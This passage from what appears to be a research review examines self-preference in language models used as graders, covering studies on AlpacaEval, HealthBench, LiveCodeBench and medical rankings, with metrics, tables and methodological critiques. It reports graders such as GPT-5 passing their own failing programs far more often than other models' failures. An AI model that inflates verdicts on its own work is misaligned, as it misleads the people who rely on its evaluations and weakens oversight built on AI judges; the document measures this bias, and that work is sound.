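The graders came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and the panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each grader compared its answers with one opponent's, in both orders, on 500 prompts from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval (general instructions), a set of German sentences to translate into English, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The figures below are from AlpacaEval.

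Subtracting the panel's score can change which model appears to favour itself. In comparisons between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5% of the wins, Qwen gave them 52.3%, and Llama gave them 50.0%. Measured against the panel, Llama favoured its own answers by 4.5 percentage points, while Qwen slightly underrated its own. Without the panel's score, Qwen would seem to be favouring itself.

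Large models had much lower scores than small ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score of the Qwen2.5 models fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models judge quality more accurately. Greater accuracy may explain the trend even if self-preference stayed the same. A grader choosing at random gives its own answers half the wins, so if the panel gave a weak model's answers only 8% of the wins, random choice alone would produce a DBG score of 42. When a strong model's answers should win more than half the time, random errors lower its score and can mask a real bias.

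The researchers also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have also been taught to follow instructions. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points and the post-trained version 0.2. Self-preference can therefore exist before post-training, although the base model's poor grading may again explain part of its score. Models trained to reason at length also showed self-preference. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 4.8 points, against 2.6 for the ordinary post-trained version.

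Making the texts more alike reduced the scores. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the base Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and its 70-billion-parameter opponent's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous style lowered the scores of two post-trained Qwen2.5 models, from 8.4 to 5.9 and from 2.0 to 1.2. Fine-tuning on the same 200,000 conversations had a similar effect, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 2.1 to 1.1. Both results fit a preference for familiar style, though a grader with consistent preferences that didn't depend on who wrote the answer would behave the same way.

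The panel is too imprecise to measure differences of a few points reliably. On 100 prompts, it agreed with human annotators about the better answer in 74 cases, and its overall win rate differed from theirs by 3 points. For the style experiment, the researchers removed DeepSeek-V3, which had done the rewriting, from the panel. Before any rewriting, the base Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.3 points with this smaller panel, compared with 0.4 with the full panel, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.7 compared with 21.6. The change of panel probably caused both 2.9-point shifts, which are as large as many of the scores reported for big models.

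### Skilled graders that favour themselves

A poor grader can look impartial only because its verdicts are random. Yang and colleagues therefore measured self-preference and grading skill separately in 20 models, most of them from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25. The reference score for each answer was the average of the two.

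To measure skill, they gave each grader 100 pairs of other models' answers whose reference scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and counted how often it picked the better one. They set the bar for a competent grader at 80%. To measure self-preference, they used pairs with nearly equal scores, at most 0.25 apart:

self-preference = (rate of picking its own answer in both orders) − (rate of picking a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair)

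The baseline is needed because graders differ in how often the order of the answers decides their verdict. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, but its baseline was also 0.7%, so the low rate is not evidence of a bias against its own answers. Its skill was 51%, hardly better than guessing.

| Grader | Skill | Picks its own | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
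|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 85% | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 85% | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 83% | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

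Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Six models combined skill of at least 80% with self-preference above 8 points: the first five in the table and the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B, at +9.0. Yang and colleagues call these models "Machiavellian judges", but have no evidence of the motive the name implies. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, also had skill of at least 80% but disfavoured their own answers by more than 8 points. A grader's ability to recognise a clearly better answer is therefore of little use in predicting whether it favours itself when the difference is small.

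How much of this is bias depends on whether the paired answers were really equal in quality. The two reference graders typically disagreed about a single answer by 0.38 points, more than the 0.25-point difference allowed within a pair. As a check, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality, and they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is respectable because the researchers had chosen hard cases, but some paired answers may still have differed in quality.

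A grader's general preferences for length or style are harder to rule out as an explanation. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes them, but at most one of two answers can win in both orders, so the baseline averages over winners and losers and mainly measures how consistent the grader is. Suppose LongCat prefers long, orderly answers and writes unusually long, orderly ones. It would pick its own answers more often than the baseline, but it would pick another model's just as often if that model wrote the same way. Testing for this would require checking how the other 19 graders judged LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

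The study also reports results by type of task, but they cannot show whether self-preference grows as tasks become more open-ended, because its tables give different figures for the same model and task. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking on text generation, one table gives a self-preference of 0.86 and another gives 0.336.

### A shared taste for model-written text

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) compares several graders on the same text. It uses data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, who reported what they called "AI–AI bias". For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they paired a human description with one by each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models then chose between the human and machine versions, shown in both orders.

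Where Laurito and colleagues had human choices for comparison, the models chose machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. People chose GPT-4's descriptions over human-written ones 36% of the time, while the five models did so between 77% and 95% of the time.

GPT-4 chooses its own text far more often than people do, but the other four models favour GPT-4's text too. If a study has only one grader and compares that model's text with human text, a general preference for machine-written text looks the same as self-preference.

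Żatuchin separates the two by arranging the results in a matrix, with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as grader, or "selector". In the invented three-model example below, each cell is the percentage of trials in which the grader chose the machine text over the human one.

| Text written by | A chooses | B chooses | C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 70 |
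| C | 65 | 55 | 60 |

Model A chooses its own text 90% of the time, more than it chooses anyone else's and more than the others choose A's. Even so, there is no self-preference in this table. Every grader ranks A's text first, and A is keener than the other graders on all machine text. These two facts account for the 90 exactly. Self-preference would appear as diagonal cells, where writer and grader are the same, that are higher than their row and column predict. Żatuchin writes the share in each cell as

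y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + error

where a_i is the general appeal of writer i, b_j is grader j's general liking for machine text, and γ is the own-model premium. In a complete matrix, γ equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others. In the example both averages are 71.7, so γ is zero.

In the real data, the premium γ was +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for paper abstracts and +5.4 for films. The pooled premium was +1.9, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also recalculated it for all 120 ways of assigning the graders to the writers as "self", and 17 of them gave a pooled premium at least as large as the real one. A writer's own model chose its text most often in only four of the 15 rows.

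Order effects could have hidden a premium in individual cells. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, the order of the answers decided 72% of items, compared with 26% when it judged other models' descriptions. This lowered Llama's share for its own text from 83% to 63%. But Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, and across the four rows with suitable records, removing the items decided by order barely changed the average contrast.

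The study had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points, so a large effect in these data is unlikely. It could easily have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points, and for films alone it had only a 42% chance of detecting 5 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recalculate the figures from public data.

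Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered factual questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model, and found a premium of 14.8 points. But in that experiment a model's own passage restates the answer the model would give without it, so the model may favour the passage simply because the two match. The descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiment all drew on the same facts about each item, which removes most of that effect.

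### Comparing graders on the same text

Other matrices do show favouritism. Awuni and colleagues had four model families from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare each other's answers to 194 prompts, most of them open-ended. They used models of two sizes from each family, and no model graded its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards another model in the same family.

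A grader's bias towards its own family should be measured against what other graders gave the same answers. In their data, other graders gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the available wins and Yi's 42.1%, while graders from the same family gave them 62.0% and 49.7%, a difference of 7.6 points for both. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Comparing how one grader scored different families is misleading here, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. On that comparison, the Qwen grader had an apparent bias of 16 points, since it gave other families' answers 46% on average, and the Yi grader looked impartial, since it gave Yi's answers no more than it gave the others.

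Adjusting for human verdicts barely changed the estimate. The verdicts came from two annotators who agreed on only two thirds of the items. The analysis used only those items, so small differences in quality may remain. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the graders' choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which would tend to make a real family preference look weaker.

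An average of 6.7 points is larger than any own-model premium consistent with Żatuchin's data, so low statistical power does not fully explain the disagreement, but differences between the tasks may. Short descriptions of the same facts give models little room for a distinctive style, and in Laurito and colleagues' experiment the other option was always a human text. Awuni and colleagues used longer, freer answers and compared one model's with another's, so a slight preference for familiar text could decide more of the verdicts.

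Tests of the newest graders also give mixed results. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing quality of 90 model-written texts, including essays, reports and academic pieces, from 0 to 10. With no author named, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted from the scores graders gave to other families' texts, and Gemini scored its own 0.55 higher. Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. The direction of each difference held for at least 25 of the 30 writing tasks. With only three families, each prediction depends on just six pairings of a grader with another family's texts, so if one grader marked one rival's texts unusually low, all three estimates would shift.

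Claude's negative result matches Yang and colleagues' result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study. The methods differ too much to show that Claude models have changed, but a result for one Claude model is clearly a poor guide to the next.

### Changing only the stated author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed each model's prose style from the comparison by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated their own and each other's selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

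Without labels, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. That figure excludes Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same marks. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference vary between graders.

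The researchers then showed the graders selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The "own" label raised the mark by 0.43 points on average, while the true author made almost no difference. Compared with their marks for unlabelled selections, six graders gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its marks, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. When the graders rated full research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12, so the label did not simply make the graders more generous.

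Brand names had a less consistent effect. Popov took four human-written texts and changed only the file name given in the prompt, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". On average, Gemini marked texts 0.05 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, while GPT marked them 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower. The effect varied widely between texts. For Claude, it ranged from −0.56 for a book extract to +0.75 for an exam answer. Brand names convey a reputation as well as authorship, which may be why their effect differs from that of the words "your own".

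When Popov put names on texts written by the graders' own families, seeing their own name added about 0.02 points to the marks from GPT and Claude, and 0.16 to those from Gemini. Claude's increase was no more than chance would explain. When the texts were unlabelled, the marks had shifted by 0.28 to 0.55 points, so something in the writing affected these graders more than the name did.

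## The same graders on objective and subjective criteria

Most of the studies described so far tested either questions with an answer key or open-ended writing. They used different graders and measures, so comparing their results cannot show whether self-preference grows as answers become harder to check. Pombal and colleagues had the same twelve graders apply both objective and subjective criteria in the same format. The graders, all from 2025, were three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), two Llama 4 models (Scout and Maverick), three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 30 and 235 billion), GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every prompt and judged all twelve models' answers one criterion at a time.

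Two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, are verifiable. IFEval has simple rules, such as not using commas. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, where each unit test served as one criterion and the grader had to predict whether a program would pass the test by reading it. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has criteria ranging from factual accuracy to tone.

### A ratio of false-pass rates

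For each grader and generator, the researchers took the criteria that the generator's answers had failed and calculated the share that the grader marked as met. They then divided one rate by another:

false-pass ratio = (false-pass rate on the grader's own failures) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means that the grader overlooks its own failures as often as other models'. The denominator excludes models from the grader's own family, because favouritism towards them would raise it and hide self-preference. The ratio builds on the harmful self-preference propensity from the MATH500 study by adding a comparison with other models' failures.

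The ratio can be large just because the second rate is small. Rates of 20% and 1% give a ratio of 20, while rates of 60% and 40% give a ratio of only 1.5, even though the gaps are nearly the same, at 19 and 20 percentage points.

Very lenient graders have the opposite problem. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures. Whether this model shows more self-preference on code or on HealthBench also depends on the measure. Its ratio was higher on code (1.54 versus 1.16), but its gap was larger on HealthBench (7.7 points versus 4.9).

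### The largest ratios are on code

These are the ratios for six of the graders, with 95% intervals. The two intervals marked ≈ are rough estimates from the published counts.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (≈0.9–1.9) | 5.97 (≈5.0–7.2) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
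| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

If self-preference rose as checkability fell, the highest ratios should be on HealthBench. Instead, the three highest of all belong to GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-4B (2.21) on LiveCodeBench. The underlying false-pass rates show that small denominators are only part of the reason:

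| Grader | IFEval: own / others' | LiveCodeBench: own / others' | HealthBench: own / others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 38.0% / 1.9% | 8.3% / 5.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% / 18.5% | 19.9% / 3.3% | 8.4% / 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% / 36.6% | 29.7% / 16.6% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% / 70.6% | 77.8% / 57.9% | 17.0% / 24.1% |

GPT-5 nearly always detected when an unrelated model's program would fail a test, but it missed more than a third of its own failures. The gap between these two miss rates was 36 points on code and 3 on HealthBench. Of the twelve graders, eight had a larger gap on LiveCodeBench than on HealthBench, and ten had a larger gap on IFEval than on HealthBench. On HealthBench, both Llama models, Qwen3-4B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly stricter with their own failures than with other models'.

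Results also differ between the two verifiable benchmarks. Qwen3-235B had the largest gap of any grader on IFEval, 18 points, but on code it passed its own failed answers slightly less often than those of other models. So whether a program can check the answer explains little of the variation between benchmarks.

The figures for strong models rest on few failures. GPT-5 broke only 32 IFEval rules and, as grader, wrongly marked seven of them as followed. If it had done so for five, its ratio would have been 1.05 instead of 1.47. On LiveCodeBench it failed 337 tests, but these came from far fewer programs, since the benchmark had 177 problems with about 33 tests each. A grader that wrongly judges a program correct may pass dozens of its failed tests. The intervals come from resampling individual tests as if they were independent, so the interval around 20.15 is probably too narrow.

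### What remains after allowing for difficulty

The ratio compares a grader's verdicts on different models' failures, so it also depends on how convincing those failures are. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the same kind of comparison produced a correlation of 0.95 between a model family's apparent bias and the strength of its answers.

Strong models' mistakes on LiveCodeBench are harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve graders judged with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. GPT-oss-120B, the only other model from GPT-5's family in the study, wrongly marked GPT-5's failed tests as passed even more often than its own.

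Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by the graders' average accuracy on them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 for programs with 50–60% average accuracy, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. At 80–90%, where mistakes were easier to see, it passed none of its own few failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratios were between 1.3 and 2.8 in all four groups. GPT-oss-120B's results were less consistent. Its ratios in the two harder groups, 1.1 and 2.0, were compatible with no self-preference, but its ratios in the two easier groups were 4.0 and 7.4.

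Another check compared GPT-5's failures with those of one strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as likely as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests and the intervals are wide, but none extends below 3.1. On HealthBench, the same comparisons gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. Differences in difficulty explain part of the ratio of 20, but GPT-5 still favours itself more on code than on medical replies.

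These checks match programs by how misleading they are to graders in general, but GPT-5 may be misled by different programs. It may repeat the reasoning that led to its own faulty program, much as the medical graders misread the same scan twice, yet easily detect a different mistake in another model's program that fails the same test.

On HealthBench, comparing models of similar quality raised some graders' ratios and lowered others. When the researchers used only unrelated models from the same third of the quality ranking, Qwen3-235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. GPT-5's fell from 1.54 to 1.38 but remained above 1.

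### More and less subjective criteria within HealthBench

Comparing criteria within one benchmark avoids some of the differences between code and medical advice, and these comparisons give the hypothesis more support. An early version of the study reported more self-preference on criteria about communication quality and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy or following instructions. It can take judgement to decide how urgently a reply should send someone to hospital, whereas it is often clear from the text whether a reply follows an instruction.

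The later version analysed 211,872 verdicts with a regression that separated what a criterion assesses from the theme of the conversation, and adjusted for each grader's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The figures below show how much more grading their own answers raised graders' odds of giving a false pass than it did in a baseline group. The baseline is accuracy criteria for the rows about what a criterion assesses, and criteria without a theme label for the rows about themes.

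| Type of criterion | Extra effect of authorship on the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses communication quality | ×0.97 | 0.83–1.13 |
| Assesses instruction-following | ×0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |
| Theme: communication | ×6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | ×2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Theme: global health | ×2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |
| Theme: seeking context | ×1.3 | 0.9–1.8 |

The effect of the conversation's theme remained, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. But the effect of authorship did not clearly differ between criteria that assess communication quality and those that assess accuracy or instruction-following. This comparison tests the hypothesis more directly than comparing themes, because even a conversation about an emergency has some criteria that are matters of fact. Authorship had a slightly larger effect on criteria that describe a fault, such as being too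 wordy, raising the odds of overlooking the fault by a further 8%.

How often doctors disagree is another measure of how subjective the themes are. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by doctors on 34 of the benchmark's more general criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking context. If self-preference rose with disagreement, it should be strongest for seeking context, but the regression found no clear extra effect there.

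Much of the doctors' disagreement also came from missing information. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When the medical question itself had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases not marked as uncertain. HealthBench therefore mixes factual questions, incomplete questions and matters of taste, so a single ratio for the whole benchmark is weak evidence about taste.

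A related bias does seem to follow the expected pattern. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether graders favour models trained on their output, using Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. The favouritism was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones. However, the paper classed programming as subjective because a task can have many good solutions. LiveCodeBench would count as subjective under that classification, even though its tests give a definite result, and the large ratios on code would then support the hypothesis.

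### From verdicts to scores

HealthBench combines weighted verdicts into a score out of 100. To see how much favouritism changed these scores, Pombal and colleagues took the difference between a grader's score for a model and that model's reference score, then subtracted the grader's average difference across all twelve models. By this measure, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Five of the twelve graders lowered their own scores.

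A shift of 4.6 points would not have changed GPT-5's rank, because its reference score of 71 was 8 points above the next model's. A shift that size could easily reorder the middle of the table, where Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B were within two points of each other. Gemma 3 4B's grading would have changed the ranking much more. It marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, and adding all its shifts to the reference scores moves Gemma 3 4B from tenth place to fifth, about level with GPT-5.

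Self-preference accounts for only part of that movement. Gemma 3 4B also raised the scores of the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. Six other graders overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, but no other grader's shift for it came close to its own 10.9-point shift. GPT-5's shift for itself also stands out among capable graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-5's score by 1.9 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.0, while Qwen3-235B lowered it by 0.4.

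### A reference verdict made of graders

The reference verdict on HealthBench is the majority vote of five models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five are also among the graders and generators being tested, so the study's results cannot be used to rank the benchmarks by how much self-preference graders show on them.

A HealthBench answer counts as failing a criterion only when at least three of these five models say so, so an answer that most of them wrongly pass is not counted as a failure. The remaining failures are ones that models tend to recognise, which keeps false-pass rates low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 36.6% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval but only 3.3% on HealthBench. This difference doesn't show that it judges medical advice ten times as reliably as it checks for commas. Both the ratio and the gap depend on these rates,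 so neither makes the benchmarks comparable.

The vote can also hide self-preference. If GPT-oss-120B passes its own poor reply and two other panel members agree, the reply counts as good in the reference and the mistake is not counted. When the researchers rebuilt the reference without each grader's own vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.30, the same as on IFEval. GPT-5 was not on the panel, but its ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.68. Most other graders' ratios barely changed, and all remained far below the largest ones on code.

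Removing one vote does not remove preferences that the remaining models share. Doctors would not provide a precise standard either, because they disagree with each other. Pombal and colleagues checked models against doctors' verdicts, and the models scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. On a comparable measure, Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between doctors ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

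### Newer graders on medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares how different graders rank the same answers, so it doesn't need a panel verdict. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and ranked all eight unsigned answers to each. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven graders did. All eight favoured their own answers. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's newer models therefore show the same tendency that GPT-5 showed on HealthBench.

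The graders also scored each answer on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness. Removing these criteria for 100 questions left average self-preference almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Self-preference varied between medical specialties no more than chance would predict, but it differed greatly between graders. The study did not test the same models on a verifiable task such as coding, so it cannot show whether they would favour themselves less there.

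The rankings also have a ceiling. Other graders already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place. It did so almost every time, which gave it a bias of 0.97. Other graders ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers lower, which left Sol more room to raise them, so its bias of 2.94 does not mean it is three times as biased as Opus.

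## Separating self-preference from the difficulty of the question

A grader may prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one because the question is too hard for it, and it might have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues raise this objection to studies of harmful self-preference, which measure it only on questions where the grader's own answer was the worse of the two. Those are mostly questions the grader finds hard. The paper compares the grader to a student who could not solve a problem and then sees it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess or rely on a superficial feature of the options.

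A grader that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time, giving it a harmful propensity of 50% even though authorship did not affect its verdicts. Most of the rates that Roytburg and colleagues measured lie between 20% and 60%, so they are weak evidence of favouritism without a baseline.

### Solving a question and grading it

The objection assumes that models grade badly on questions they cannot answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this by having eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect. They scored the graders with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high when a grader accepts most of the correct answers and few of the wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 on the questions it had answered correctly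 and 33 on those it had got wrong. The gap for the other graders ranged from 32 to 56 points.

Much of that gap comes from the mix of right and wrong answers the graders had to mark. When a strong model fails a question, weaker models tend to fail it too, so most of the answers it marks for that question are wrong. The graders were also lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. They therefore did worst where wrong answers were common, whether or not they had solved the question. After allowing for this, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a question and grading it well. The objection doesn't depend on a strong link, though, because a grader that passes everyone's wrong answers will also pass its own.

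Other studies found a closer connection between solving problems and judging answers. In *JudgeBench* (2024), models picked the correct one of two answers about as often as they could solve the problem themselves. GPT-4o picked correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On coding problems, however, the models were better at solving than at judging. *S2J* (2025) also reports that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Difficulty is therefore one of several causes of bad grading.

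Chenle Chen, Yangbo Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, express the idea as a simple model. The grader works out its own solution and approves an answer if the two match. Let c be the probability that its solution is right, and ρ the probability that its solution matches an answer that is wrong. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

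discrimination = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

A grader that solves 60% of questions (c = 0.6) scores 0.75 when its errors rarely match those in the answers it grades (ρ = 0.1). If ρ rises to 0.6, it scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though it still solves most questions. A model probably repeats its own errors more often than it makes anyone else's, so ρ should be highest when it grades itself. This calculation applies only to questions that have a single right answer and that the grader judges without a rubric or outside evidence.

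Chenle Chen and colleagues also show how pooling easy and hard questions can mislead. A grader that gave higher marks on easy-looking questions without reading the answers would seem to have some skill, because answers to easy questions are more often correct. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem, and the control that Roytburg and colleagues designed works the same way.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

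Before adding the control, Roytburg and colleagues split a grader's bias into two parts. For each comparison, they take the probability that the grader votes for its own answer. Let SP be the average of that probability over all comparisons, and let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the grader's answer really is better, according to an answer key or a panel. The overall bias is the difference, as in the DBG score:

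Bias = SP − Acc

Now let H be the average probability of a vote for itself when its own answer is worse, and L the average when its own answer is better. The first case makes up a share 1 − Acc of the comparisons and the second a share Acc, so

SP = (1 − Acc)·H + Acc·L

Subtracting Acc from both sides and collecting terms gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·H − Acc·(1 − L)

The first term is *unearned credit*, the votes a grader gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is *unrecognised merit*, the votes it withholds from them when they are better. H is the same as the MATH500 study's harmful self-preference propensity, except that Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

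Suppose a grader's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, with H = 0.6 and L = 0.9. Its unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, its unrecognised merit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and its bias is the difference, 0.04. If L fell to 0.85, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be zero, but the grader would still give its own answers 60% of the vote when they were worse.

The formula also shows why random grading inflates the DBG scores of weak models. When H and L are both 0.5, the bias is 0.5 − Acc, which rises as accuracy falls.

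Roytburg and colleagues then study only H, because they consider only unearned credit harmful. But a grader can also favour itself by recognising its own correct work more readily than that of others, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with steps in maths solutions. Studying H alone misses this, because it would raise L instead.

### The matched control

To find out how much of H depends on authorship, the researchers measured how often the same grader votes for someone else's losing answer to the same question. The procedure has five steps.

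1. Take a question on which the grader's answer lost to an opponent's, according to the key or the panel.
2. Show the grader both answers in both orders, and average the probability it gives its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to this question also lost to the opponent's.
4. Put each of these in place of the grader's answer, leave the opponent's answer as it is, and measure the probability again.
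5. Subtract the average for the substitutes from the probability the grader gave its own answer.

In an invented example, a question asks for the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7. The opponent correctly answers 2 and the grader answers 4. The grader then gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, an average of 0.60. Two other models also got the question wrong, and the grader gives their answers 0.58 and 0.52 against the same opponent, an average of 0.55. The excess is the difference between the two averages, 0.05. The original measure would have recorded 60% harmful self-preference, but the grader also gives other models' wrong answers 55 of those 60 points on average.

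A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess could be due to chance. It divides the average by its standard error, √(variance / N), where N is the number of questions. If the excess averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20, then 50 questions give t = 1.8, and a grader with no self-preference would reach or exceed that value about 4% of the time. With 20 questions, the same average gives t = 1.1, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time. The test detects only a positive excess, so a p-value near 1 means the grader preferred the substitutes to its own answer.

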